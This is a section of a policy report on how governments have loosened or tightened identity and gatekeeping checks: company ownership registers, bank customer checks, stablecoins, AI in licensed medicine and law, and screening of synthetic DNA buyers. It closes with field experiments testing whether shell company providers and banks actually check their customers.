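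Few companies must still report their beneficial owners. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* gives FinCEN's estimate of 28,000, fewer than one in a thousand of those originally covered. Only about 13,000 of them had filed by the end of 2025.

Transparency International U.S.'s *Treasury Rule Enables Drug Cartels and Corrupt Officials to Launder Money* (2026) cites a drug-trafficking group that used front companies in Massachusetts to receive, repackage and redistribute fentanyl. The case shows that criminals use American companies, but not that a register would have stopped this group. In FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, the head of the National District Attorneys Association makes the more modest claim that the exemption makes it harder for prosecutors investigating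 shell companies to tell bad actors from legitimate businesses. Public comments on the interim rule were more divided. Aschettino counts 118 letters, of which 40 supported the exemptions, 28 opposed them and 50 took no side.

GAO recommended in May 2026 that the Treasury identify ways to deal with the risks the exemptions had created. The Treasury disagreed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026). The journal's publisher, the American Bankers Association, complains that banks cannot carry the burden of identifying owners alone.

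International pressure has not changed the policy either. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, raised the United States from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant" on company ownership in March 2024, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). FATF published its next full evaluation on December 1, 2026. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the country scored well on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness, but that FATF criticised the exemption and placed the United States under enhanced follow-up, with three years to fix its main deficiencies. FATF also objected that American lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents still have no comprehensive duty to screen for laundering.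 Because the register is gone too, two strangers can pay an agent to form a company without anyone having to find out who they are.

### Deleting the reports

FinCEN also decided to delete what Americans had already filed. It will search the database once for signs that a person is American, such as a US passport or driving licence, and remove the matching records. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues add in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that FinCEN will keep information about Americans filed after February 10, 2027.

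According to FinCEN, companies had already incurred about 40% of the expected first-year costs by the end of 2024. That is roughly $9 billion, spent mostly on reports that the government now intends to delete. Privacy is one argument for deletion, since the state has no obvious reason to keep personal data that it says it doesn't need. But deletion also makes the policy harder to reverse. Venable points out that a later administration could restore the duty by writing a new rule, because the Act is still law, but every company would have to file again. Researchers would also lose the best evidence on whether the reports were useful.

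The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains their main argument, that a power to make exemptions does not let FinCEN exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover. The argument is serious because exempting more than 99% of companies leaves very little of the Act in operation. A coalition of 25 other states wants the opposite result and has urged the Supreme Court to hear challenges to the Act's constitutionality, which a federal appeals court upheld in December 2025.

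The earlier prediction that governments would loosen checks quietly was wrong here, because the United States announced the change in a press release. Wilson's scheme can explain the difference, since the Act's costs were spread widely. The prediction that states would protect their own residents more carefully than foreigners fits better. The United States still requires its banks to identify their corporate customers, but it lets people anywhere in the world form an American company without telling the federal government who they are.

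### Britain checks that directors exist

Since 2016 Britain has published the names of people who control companies, but for years Companies House accepted almost anything people filed. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company and named the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director without Cable's knowledge, to show how easy it was. In 2018 a court convicted Brewer of filing false information.

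The UK government consulted on identity checks in 2019 but did not legislate until after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which made anonymous Russian money in London a political embarrassment. Within weeks, Parliament passed a law to reveal the foreign owners of British property, and in 2023 it passed a broader one, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act. The invasion seems to have drawn political attention to a reform that officials had already prepared.

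Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before Companies House will register their company. They can do this for free through a government app, which compares a photo of their face with an identity document, or through an agent supervised under anti-money-laundering rules. People who control a company must verify too. Existing directors had until November 2026, and Companies House expected six to seven million people to complete the check by then.

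Verification makes a repeat of Brewer's demonstration much harder. It confirms that a director is a real person with a genuine document, but not that this person runs the company or that the declared owner is the real one. Someone who lends his name to a criminal for £200 can pass the check with his own passport. The number of verified people will therefore measure compliance better than honesty, and it won't show whether the checks stop determined criminals.

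For two founders in Leeds, the check takes a few minutes. They will notice the fee more, because Companies House raised it for online registration from £12 to £50 in May 2024 and to £100 in February 2026. The government justified the checks as a way to reduce fraud and make the register reliable, and did not cite AI. It first proposed them three years before ChatGPT came out.

### Europe's registers closed to the public

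The European Union required its members to set up registers of company owners in 2015 and to open them to the public in 2018. A Luxembourg company and a business owner objected that this exposed owners' details to strangers who had no good reason to see them. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice sided with them, ruling that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection and that the EU had not shown it to be strictly necessary. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their public registers within days, and others followed, although a few countries such as Latvia kept theirs open.

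The ruling changed only who could look at the information. A small company in Luxembourg still has to report its owners, and the police and banks can still consult the register. The court also accepted that journalists and campaigners against money laundering have a legitimate interest in access. A 2024 directive made that access a right, which member states had to put into their own law by July 10, 2026. A reporter investigating a company should now be able to consult the register, but a curious neighbour or a competitor should not.

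Some ownership registers are closed even to the officials who are supposed to use them. *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reports that FATF criticised Italy in April for blocking access to its ownership database, even for law enforcement. Italy has kept the legal duty to report ownership that the United States dropped, but its police may have learned little more about who owns companies as a result.

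The court's reasoning would not have supported the American reversal, because the court objected to public access and FinCEN's database was confidential from the start. The EU also later strengthened the reporting duty. Its new rules, for example, make foreign companies register their owners if they buy land in the EU. They also keep the duty on domestic companies, which closes the kind of route that the Russian businessman could take through Delaware.

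### One rulebook for EU banks

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies from July 10, 2027. Until now, the EU has set most of its anti-money laundering rules by directive, which each member state writes into its own law, leaving differences that criminals can exploit. A regulation applies directly, so banks in every member state will follow the same text.

An existing test counts a person as a company's beneficial owner if he holds more than 25% of it, and the new test lowers this to 25% or more. If four friends each own a quarter of a start-up, none of them meets the present test by shareholding, but all four will meet the new one. Banks will also have to refresh a higher-risk customer's information at least once a year and everyone else's at least every five years, and sooner if something relevant changes (Halkina, 2026, *Know your customer without asking too much*). The regulation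 also bans anonymous crypto accounts and stops businesses from accepting more than €10,000 in cash for goods or services.

If a bank's software flags a firm as unusual, as it might the founders' firm, the bank could put it in the higher-risk group and ask it these questions every year.

The European Commission proposed the regulation in July 2021 for reasons other than AI. Its main argument was that national rules and supervision were too uneven, and the proposal followed a series of scandals, including some €200 billion of suspicious money passing through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. The final text does allow banks to use AI to assess customers, but a human must take a meaningful part in any decision to refuse a customer, who can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. These protections partly address Van Loo's worry about unaccountable gatekeepers, and American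 law does not give them to a company whose bank turns it away.

### Digital identity in Britain

British banks already have to monitor their customers continuously. In February 2026 the Treasury and the technology department published guidance on using digital identity services for part of this work. For certain checks under the money-laundering regulations, firms may choose to use certified services listed on a government register instead of asking for another passport scan. This makes the checks easier to complete, but firms still have to meet the same standard.

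Reading the chip in a passport could also make forgery harder, because an image generator can produce a plausible picture of a passport but not the signed data on its chip. Halkina recommends combining this with a test that a live person is in front of the camera. She works in digital identity, so she has an interest in promoting the idea, but the weakness she describes is real. Britain's financial regulator fined the online bank Monzo £21.1 million in 2025 for poor controls that had let people open accounts with Buckingham Palace as their home address.

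Halkina also points out that stricter rules make fraud easier, because a fake request looks more natural when real banks often ask customers to confirm who they are. She argues that AI makes the fakes more convincing. Impersonation scams reported to Lloyds, a large British bank, rose 18% in a year. She mentions AI only as a danger to customers, not as the reason for the guidance.

The EU is building a similar option. Each member state has to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks should accept it by the end of 2027. A sole trader could then use the same wallet to open accounts in several countries. Each bank would still have to ask where her money comes from, because the wallet does not show that.

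### American banks get fewer duties

Sidley notes that, with the register gone, banks' own checks are the main source of ownership information on domestic companies. A 2016 rule requires banks to identify and verify the owners of corporate customers. The Treasury relied on this check when it argued that the country could do without the register. But the check misses companies that never open an American account, and it is harder to do well without a central record. Brandi Reynolds, a compliance consultant quoted by Bloomberg Law, said that the change makes things "more complicated" for banks' risk teams.

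The check has also become lighter. Since an order of February 13, 2026, banks no longer have to identify a company's owners every time it opens another account. According to Morrison Foerster, they can limit the check to when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on what the customer said, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. That seems sensible for a bakery opening a savings account. The Corporate Transparency Act now requires FinCEN to rewrite the 2016 rule as well, but FinCEN has not given a timetable or indicated whether banks will have to ask more or less.

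The United States is reducing other banking duties too. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they need not record why they decided against filing a suspicious-activity report. They also said that a payment just under $10,000, the threshold for reporting cash, does not by itself require such a report. A Senate bill that month proposed raising the cash threshold to $30,000 and the usual threshold for suspicious activity from $5,000 to $10,000. FinCEN has also postponed, from 2026 to 2028, a rule that would bring investment advisers under anti-money-laundering duties.

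These changes reflect a complaint from banks and some investigators that fear of fines leads banks to file millions of reports that nobody reads. In July 2024, FinCEN proposed a rule meant to address this. It would require banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, the internal systems they use to carry out their duties, to be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed", with more effort going to serious risks and less to trivial ones. Such a rule could make checks stricter for some customers and looser for others. The result for a small firm depends on which group its bank puts it in, and a young company with an unusual business has little history to show that it is low-risk.

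AI was not a stated reason for any of these measures, though the proposal encouraged banks to use new technology. But in November 2024 FinCEN had warned banks that criminals were using generative AI to make false identity documents and get past their checks, and had asked them to flag such cases in their reports. Four months later the Treasury cited those bank checks as a reason it could do without the register. The register could also contain false information, because FinCEN did not verify what companies filed, but investigators could have compared it with the banks' records.

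### A new gate for stablecoins

The United States has tightened checks most clearly on stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, forbids companies to issue payment stablecoins in the United States without approval from a federal or state regulator. It also subjects issuers to the country's main anti-money-laundering law and requires them to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

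Large issuers wanted the law because a licence makes their product respectable and lets them compete with banks for payments. Two people with a good AI model could write the software for a stablecoin in an afternoon, but they could not lawfully issue it to the American public without approval. Using a stablecoin is far easier than issuing one. Someone who receives tokens from another user in a wallet he controls himself may never become the issuer's customer, so the issuer may never learn who he is. A computer program can also control such a wallet, without needing a bank to approve an account.

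The sponsors cited consumer protection, illicit finance and the strength of the dollar as their reasons. AI appears in the law's implementation only as a way to catch criminals. The Act required the Treasury to ask for ideas on detecting illicit activity in digital assets, and its August 2025 request listed AI among the methods of interest.

AI is not the main stated reason for any of the changes in the table. Several began before generative AI was widely available, and the later American ones are mostly part of a continuing campaign against regulation. Governments may later use these checks against AI-assisted fraud.

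| Gate | Jurisdiction | Direction | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of company owners | United States | Looser | Suspended March 2025; final rule August 2026 | Burden on small businesses |
| Identity checks on directors and owners | United Kingdom | Tighter | November 2025 | Fraud and an unreliable register |
| Public access to ownership registers | European Union | Narrower, with the reporting duty intact | Ruling November 2022; new access rules July 2026 | Privacy and data protection |
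| Bank customer checks | European Union | Tighter | July 2027 | Money laundering and uneven national rules |
| Certified digital identity | United Kingdom | Easier to pass, same standard | February 2026 | Clearer rules for firms that use certified services |
| Banks' checks on company owners | United States | Looser | February 2026 | Less repeated work for banks and customers |
| Suspicious-activity reports | United States | Looser | October 2025 | Better use of banks' resources |
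| Anti-money-laundering programmes | United States | Depends on the customer's risk | Proposed July 2024 | More attention to serious risks |
| Issuing stablecoins | United States | Tighter | By January 2027 | Consumer protection, illicit finance and the dollar |

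## What is happening to professional licences and checks on buyers of synthetic DNA?

AI played little part in the changes to company and bank checks, but it is central to arguments about professional licences and checks on buyers of synthetic DNA. Some governments now let software do work that the law reserves for doctors and lawyers, while others forbid it. Governments also want companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully, partly because AI makes biological expertise easier to get.

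### What a professional licence restricts

A medical licence allows its holder to diagnose and treat illness and prescribe drugs. A law licence allows its holder to advise clients on their cases, draft documents for them and represent them in court. In most American states, anyone who does these things for other people without a licence breaks the law, even if the work is good. Anyone may publish general information, such as a website explaining how eviction works, and people may represent themselves in court. Chatbots make it harder to separate general information from licensed advice, because a user who describes her own symptoms or lease gets an answer fitted to them.

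A professional licence belongs to a person who has passed examinations and can lose it for bad work. Language models don't hold licences, so a government that wants AI to do licensed work must either waive the requirement or find a licensed person to take responsibility for the software's work.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah used a waiver to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about renewing prescriptions, in what Deseret News (2026) reports was the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced the 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a start-up, in January 2026. The patient confirms that she is in Utah, and the system reads her prescription history and asks clinical questions. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. The service costs $4 and covers 190 drugs for chronic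 conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The AI may renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for up to 90 days, and may not handle controlled substances or change a treatment.

State and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived the state requirements for its pilot. It cannot waive federal law, so the pilot partly depends on the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A former chief counsel of the agency told Politico that it might defer to the state, as it has on medical marijuana, or might later require authorisation.

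The plan is for the AI to prescribe without a doctor, as news coverage often describes, but it was not yet doing so when the state published its first results. In the first of three phases, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. Once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in a class of drugs, the AI is supposed to handle that class alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found doctors still checking the AI's work after the five-month results came out in May.

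TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory test. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. So out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that a doctor wanted to look into further, and referred about 87 that doctors thought it could have renewed.

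These figures are little evidence of whether the AI is safer or more dangerous than ordinary care. The sample was small, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the results weren't compared with those of an ordinary clinic, where a busy doctor might well approve a refill without asking for a test. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the first three months, but such reports should be rare while a doctor approves every renewal. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

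Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, thought Utah's prescription renewal pilot deserved serious analysis because rural patients often struggle to find a doctor. But Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports her complaint that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review. She also pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. The company's malpractice insurance may be of little use to an injured patient if those terms prevent a claim.

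The strongest opposition came from Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The board asked for a suspension, arguing that renewing a prescription is a fresh clinical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or look for side effects and new drug interactions. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot halted. The board had a fair complaint about being left out, and doctors' interest in protecting their income does not make the medical argument wrong.

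Doctronic has talked to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri about similar arrangements. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA cleared it. That would replace Utah's temporary waiver with something closer to a licence for software, which the physician Eric Bressman has argued for.

### Illinois keeps therapy for humans

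Illinois, by contrast, restricted the use of AI in therapy in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, but needs the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes sessions. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would, and the therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

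Two founders who wanted to sell an AI therapist in Chicago would therefore have to hire a human therapist and leave the therapy to her. Some companies have left the state, including the therapy app Ash, which blocked users in Illinois. Another app, Earkick, stayed available but stopped using the language of counselling in its marketing. The law's reach is limited because it exempts self-help products that do not claim to offer therapy, and people can still confide in a general chatbot that nobody advertises as a therapist. The law can therefore change what companies sell more easily than how people use chatbots. It is still unknown whether it has made people in Illinois better off.

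Utah and Illinois disagree less than they seem to. Renewing a blood-pressure drug is a narrow task with a record to check, and the AI can refer doubtful cases. Therapy is open-ended, and a bad conversation with a suicidal person may do harm before anyone reviews it. Utah also regulates mental-health chatbots. Its 2025 law requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts what their makers may do with users' data.

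### Lawyers, and software that acts like one

State courts and legislatures set most American rules on the unauthorised practice of law, and the definitions vary by state. These rules hindered cheap legal help even before AI, since a trained volunteer who tells a neighbour how to answer a debt lawsuit can break them. A company selling AI legal advice faces the same risk in every state where it has customers.

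The best-known American case against a company selling AI legal help is the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission accused the company of never having tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The case did not settle whether a robot lawyer that worked would be legal, because the commission was enforcing the law on deceptive advertising.

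AI developers now apply some licensing limits themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT still explained the law to anyone who asked. A rule like this protects the company if a user sues, but the company has strong commercial reasons to interpret it narrowly.

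The law in England and Wales is looser. It reserves only certain legal activities, such as conducting litigation, and anyone may give general legal advice. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software needs the client's approval before each step and may not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it does. The regulator thus kept the licence but let one small firm use it to do far more work. For tasks where mistakes are easy to see, this seems a better model than a waiver, because clients know whom to complain about and the regulator can punish a person.

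### Why DNA suppliers check both the order and the customer

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA usually sends its sequence to a supplier, which makes it and ships it. Nearly all orders are harmless, but some sequences come from dangerous pathogens or code for toxins.

A supplier has to check both the sequence ordered and the customer. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and a supplier that checked only sequences would have to either refuse the laboratory or sell to everyone. Checking only customers would mean investigating thousands of people who want something harmless. In practice the supplier checks the sequence first, so most buyers never go through the more expensive customer investigation. If the sequence raises a concern, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding, as Gammack explains in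 *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

AI makes checks on buyers of synthetic DNA more important because it can supply knowledge but can't make the physical molecules. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made the same connection and treated screening as a critical safeguard.

### From good practice to a funding condition

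Private companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice.

In April 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework requiring institutions with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met its screening standards. The first stage was due to start on April 26, 2025, and a stricter second stage on October 13, 2026. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding,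 which includes an estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States.

The replacement was due in early August 2025 but came out on November 5, 2026. For those fifteen months, laboratories and suppliers had a framework that the government had promised to replace, and nobody could tell them what the replacement would be. Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on October 2 that officials had still not issued the guidance they had promised for the stage due to start eleven days later.

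The new policy is much stricter than the old one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded buyers may use only certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must generally block any job that verified software has not authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect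 in October 2027.

The policy still covers only people who take federal money, although the 2025 order aimed for wider coverage. A university laboratory with federal funding must use a certified supplier, but two biologists with private investors and a good AI model may buy wherever they like. The policy therefore leaves out the small private groups that AI helps most. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but no rule requires them to.

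### Bills in Congress, and rules in Britain and Europe

Only Congress can readily close that gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would require the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. It would also give NIST a place to test screening tools and require officials to review the government's existing biosecurity powers and fill the gaps. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on August 31 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill is law, and both will lapse unless enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. California's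 Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within that state.

Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and buyers in October 2024. It is voluntary, so it reaches privately funded buyers only if their suppliers choose to follow it. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the EU to screen their sales, including those to private buyers. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before it becomes law. The EU would then have the broadest screening rules of the three on paper, but only the US rules already carry penalties.

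Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that American market-access requirements may lead foreign companies to screen as well, much as California's emissions rules influenced carmakers. Of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. Some of the others may screen without publicising it. Zakaria and colleagues think rules are usually missing because governments have not yet taken up the subject, not because anyone opposes them.

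### Why the popular rule took longer

Opposition does not explain the American delay very well either. The screening bills have sponsors in both parties, and large American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June and signed by scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening. The industry's reason, according to Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, is that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes loses a sale, so a company that skips it can win business from one that doesn't. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove that advantage. It might also suit established firms that already pay for screening, and Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture among the risks.

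The limits of presidential power better explain the policy's narrow scope. A president can attach conditions to federal grants without a new law, but binding a private company that takes no grant generally requires a statute. Mehta and Hopkins identify these jurisdictional limits and congressional gridlock as the main political obstacles. Slow administration, rather than these limits, probably explains why the part the White House could do alone was fifteen months late. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) records that another policy under the same order, on high-risk research, came out only on July 28, 2026. The screening policy also gives NIST many duties, including writing standards and testing software and suppliers, and makes them subject to available funding.

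Utah needed much less to relax its licensing rules than Congress would need to require DNA screening. One state office signed an agreement with one company, and the licensing board could object but not stop it. Patients notice immediately when a refill costs $4 and takes a few minutes, but the public doesn't see when a DNA supplier refuses a dangerous order. In Wilson's terms, the benefits of screening are diffuse. Screening doesn't face the usual organised opponent, but nobody would punish Congress for waiting another year either.

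This helps explain why a screening rule with few opponents can move more slowly than a waiver that the state's own medical board opposes. But supporters of screening may agree only on the principle and divide over costs and details once a bill reaches a vote. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the House and Senate versions and pass the combined bill early in the new Congress. If they fail despite this much support, hidden disagreement will become a more plausible explanation than a crowded calendar.

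## Do identity checks stop the people they are meant to stop?

Banks and DNA suppliers may not identify their customers even when the law requires it, and criminals may get through even when they do. Both failures are hard to measure, because criminals who get past a check do not report it. Governments mostly count what they can see, such as prosecutions, fines and seized money. Three political scientists tested gatekeepers more directly, by approaching them as customers and recording what happened.

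### Asking for an untraceable company

Corporate service providers form companies and sell them to clients. International rules require that the authorities be able to trace a shell company to its real owner. In practice, this depends on the provider asking the customer for identification. To find out whether providers ask, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, mostly in 2010 and 2011. The emails asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the customer would need.

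In 48% of the replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and in 22% it asked for no identification. The researchers calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for any documents. It was 12 in the international sample and about 11 in the American one. Offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands did much better, with a count above 25. Only ten of the 1,722 providers in the American sample asked for certified documents.

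Some emails carried obvious warning signs. The researchers assigned the different versions at random, so differences in the replies should come from the emails and not from the kinds of provider that received them. These are the results for the international sample (the remaining providers refused or asked for weaker identification):

| Customer's email | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
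|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultant from a low-risk country | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Works in government procurement in a very corrupt country | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Works for Muslim charities and comes from a country associated with terrorism | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Mentions penalties for breaking the rules | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

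Providers demanded certified documents less often from risky customers, when they should have demanded them more often. An apparently corrupt consultant could get an anonymous company about as easily as an ordinary consultant. A supposed link to terrorism did deter providers, mostly by making them less likely to reply. The researchers emphasise that offering extra money sharply reduced demands for certified documents. But it also reduced offers of anonymous companies, so their table is weaker evidence that bribery works than their summary suggests.

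The experiment consisted only of emails, and no transactions took place, according to BYU News. A provider that said it needed no identity documents might still have asked for a passport before taking payment, and one that asked for a passport might have accepted a forgery. The experiment therefore shows how often providers offered to skip the check, but not how well the check worked when they applied it.

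The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, found that the share of approaches that produced an offer without identification had risen from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met the full standard had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The list of providers had changed, so this is not good evidence of a decline. But many governments had tightened their ownership rules in the meantime, and the results give no sign that the tightening helped. (Britain's identity checks on directors came later.)

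In the first round, providers complied better in places with stricter laws, although strictness accounted for only about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. In several countries that regulated these firms, they almost always asked for documents. Providers can evidently carry out the check, and they probably did poorly elsewhere largely because nobody made them do it.

### The same test on banks

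Banks have much more to fear from regulators than a firm that sells companies online does, so one would expect them to do better. For the later experiment, the researchers set up a dozen real companies, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. They then sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks asking to open an account, varying the company's stated revenue, from $500,000 to $30 million, and the country where it was formed. Australia and New Zealand represented low risk, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh corruption, Pakistan terrorist financing, and the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles tax evasion.

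Anti-money-laundering rules tell banks to examine risky customers more closely. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, report that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies only slightly differently, if at all. In their 2021 draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism*, they called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", but in the abstract published with their replication data, they describe banks as "moderately responsive" and the effects as small. The milder wording seems fairer, because banks refused more often when the company came from Pakistan or demanded secrecy. But the 116 scholars surveyed beforehand had expected far larger effects.

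Greed does not explain this well, because banks were no keener on a company with $30 million than on one with $500,000. The researchers think that banks follow routines, so a clerk sends every corporate applicant much the same list of requirements. David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, similarly complained in 2019 that checks too often became "a tick-box process". If that is right, a new rule may only add another requirement to the list.

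The main weakness of the bank experiment is that only 22.7% of the emails got a reply. Some banks may have screened out risky customers by ignoring them. But the researchers had earlier sent the banks a harmless question, and about 75% did not answer that either, so most of the silent banks probably ignore all such emails. The experiment also covers only the first contact, and a bank that is careless then might still catch a launderer later by watching the account.

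### How much criminal money the rules recover

Another measure of the checks is how much money they take from criminals. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the rules have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the rounded figures behind this estimate. Authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, a hundred times what authorities recover.

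Pol admits that the data are poor and that his findings "cannot be definitive", but his conclusion about recovery would hold even if his figures were far off. The $3 billion would be a tenth of the total only if the world's criminals made just $30 billion a year. In an article for interest.co.nz, he also cites a United Nations figure from 2011 that put the intercepted share at 0.2%. The cost is less certain. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) estimates it at $206 billion for 2023, counting only financial institutions.

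Pol's recovery rate does not measure deterrence. If criminals would make $4 trillion a year without the checks and $3 trillion with them, the checks would prevent $1 trillion of crime a year, but the recovery rate would still be 0.1%. Pol himself had called the share of money seized only an "interim proxy" for effectiveness in *Uncomfortable truths?*.

Levi, Reuter and Halliday argue in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* that nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, so we cannot judge the rules by whether that amount falls. This undermines both Pol's $3 trillion figure and claims that the rules deter a great deal of crime.

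More recent research offers little support for deterrence. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarises a review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, who found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. If the checks were effective, launderers should charge more for getting past them. But they did find that banks' reports of suspicious transactions help investigators build cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers. Identity checks can therefore help convict people even if they don't stop them from opening accounts, provided that the name in the bank's file leads to a real person.

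### Monzo's missing scrutiny

An identity check does little if the bank accepts obviously suspect answers. Monzo, a British online bank, asked customers for their addresses, as it had to, but accepted Buckingham Palace as one customer's address. Bloomberg Law's *UK Fines Monzo £21 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* (2025) reports that the bank also opened accounts for customers who gave foreign addresses with British postcodes.

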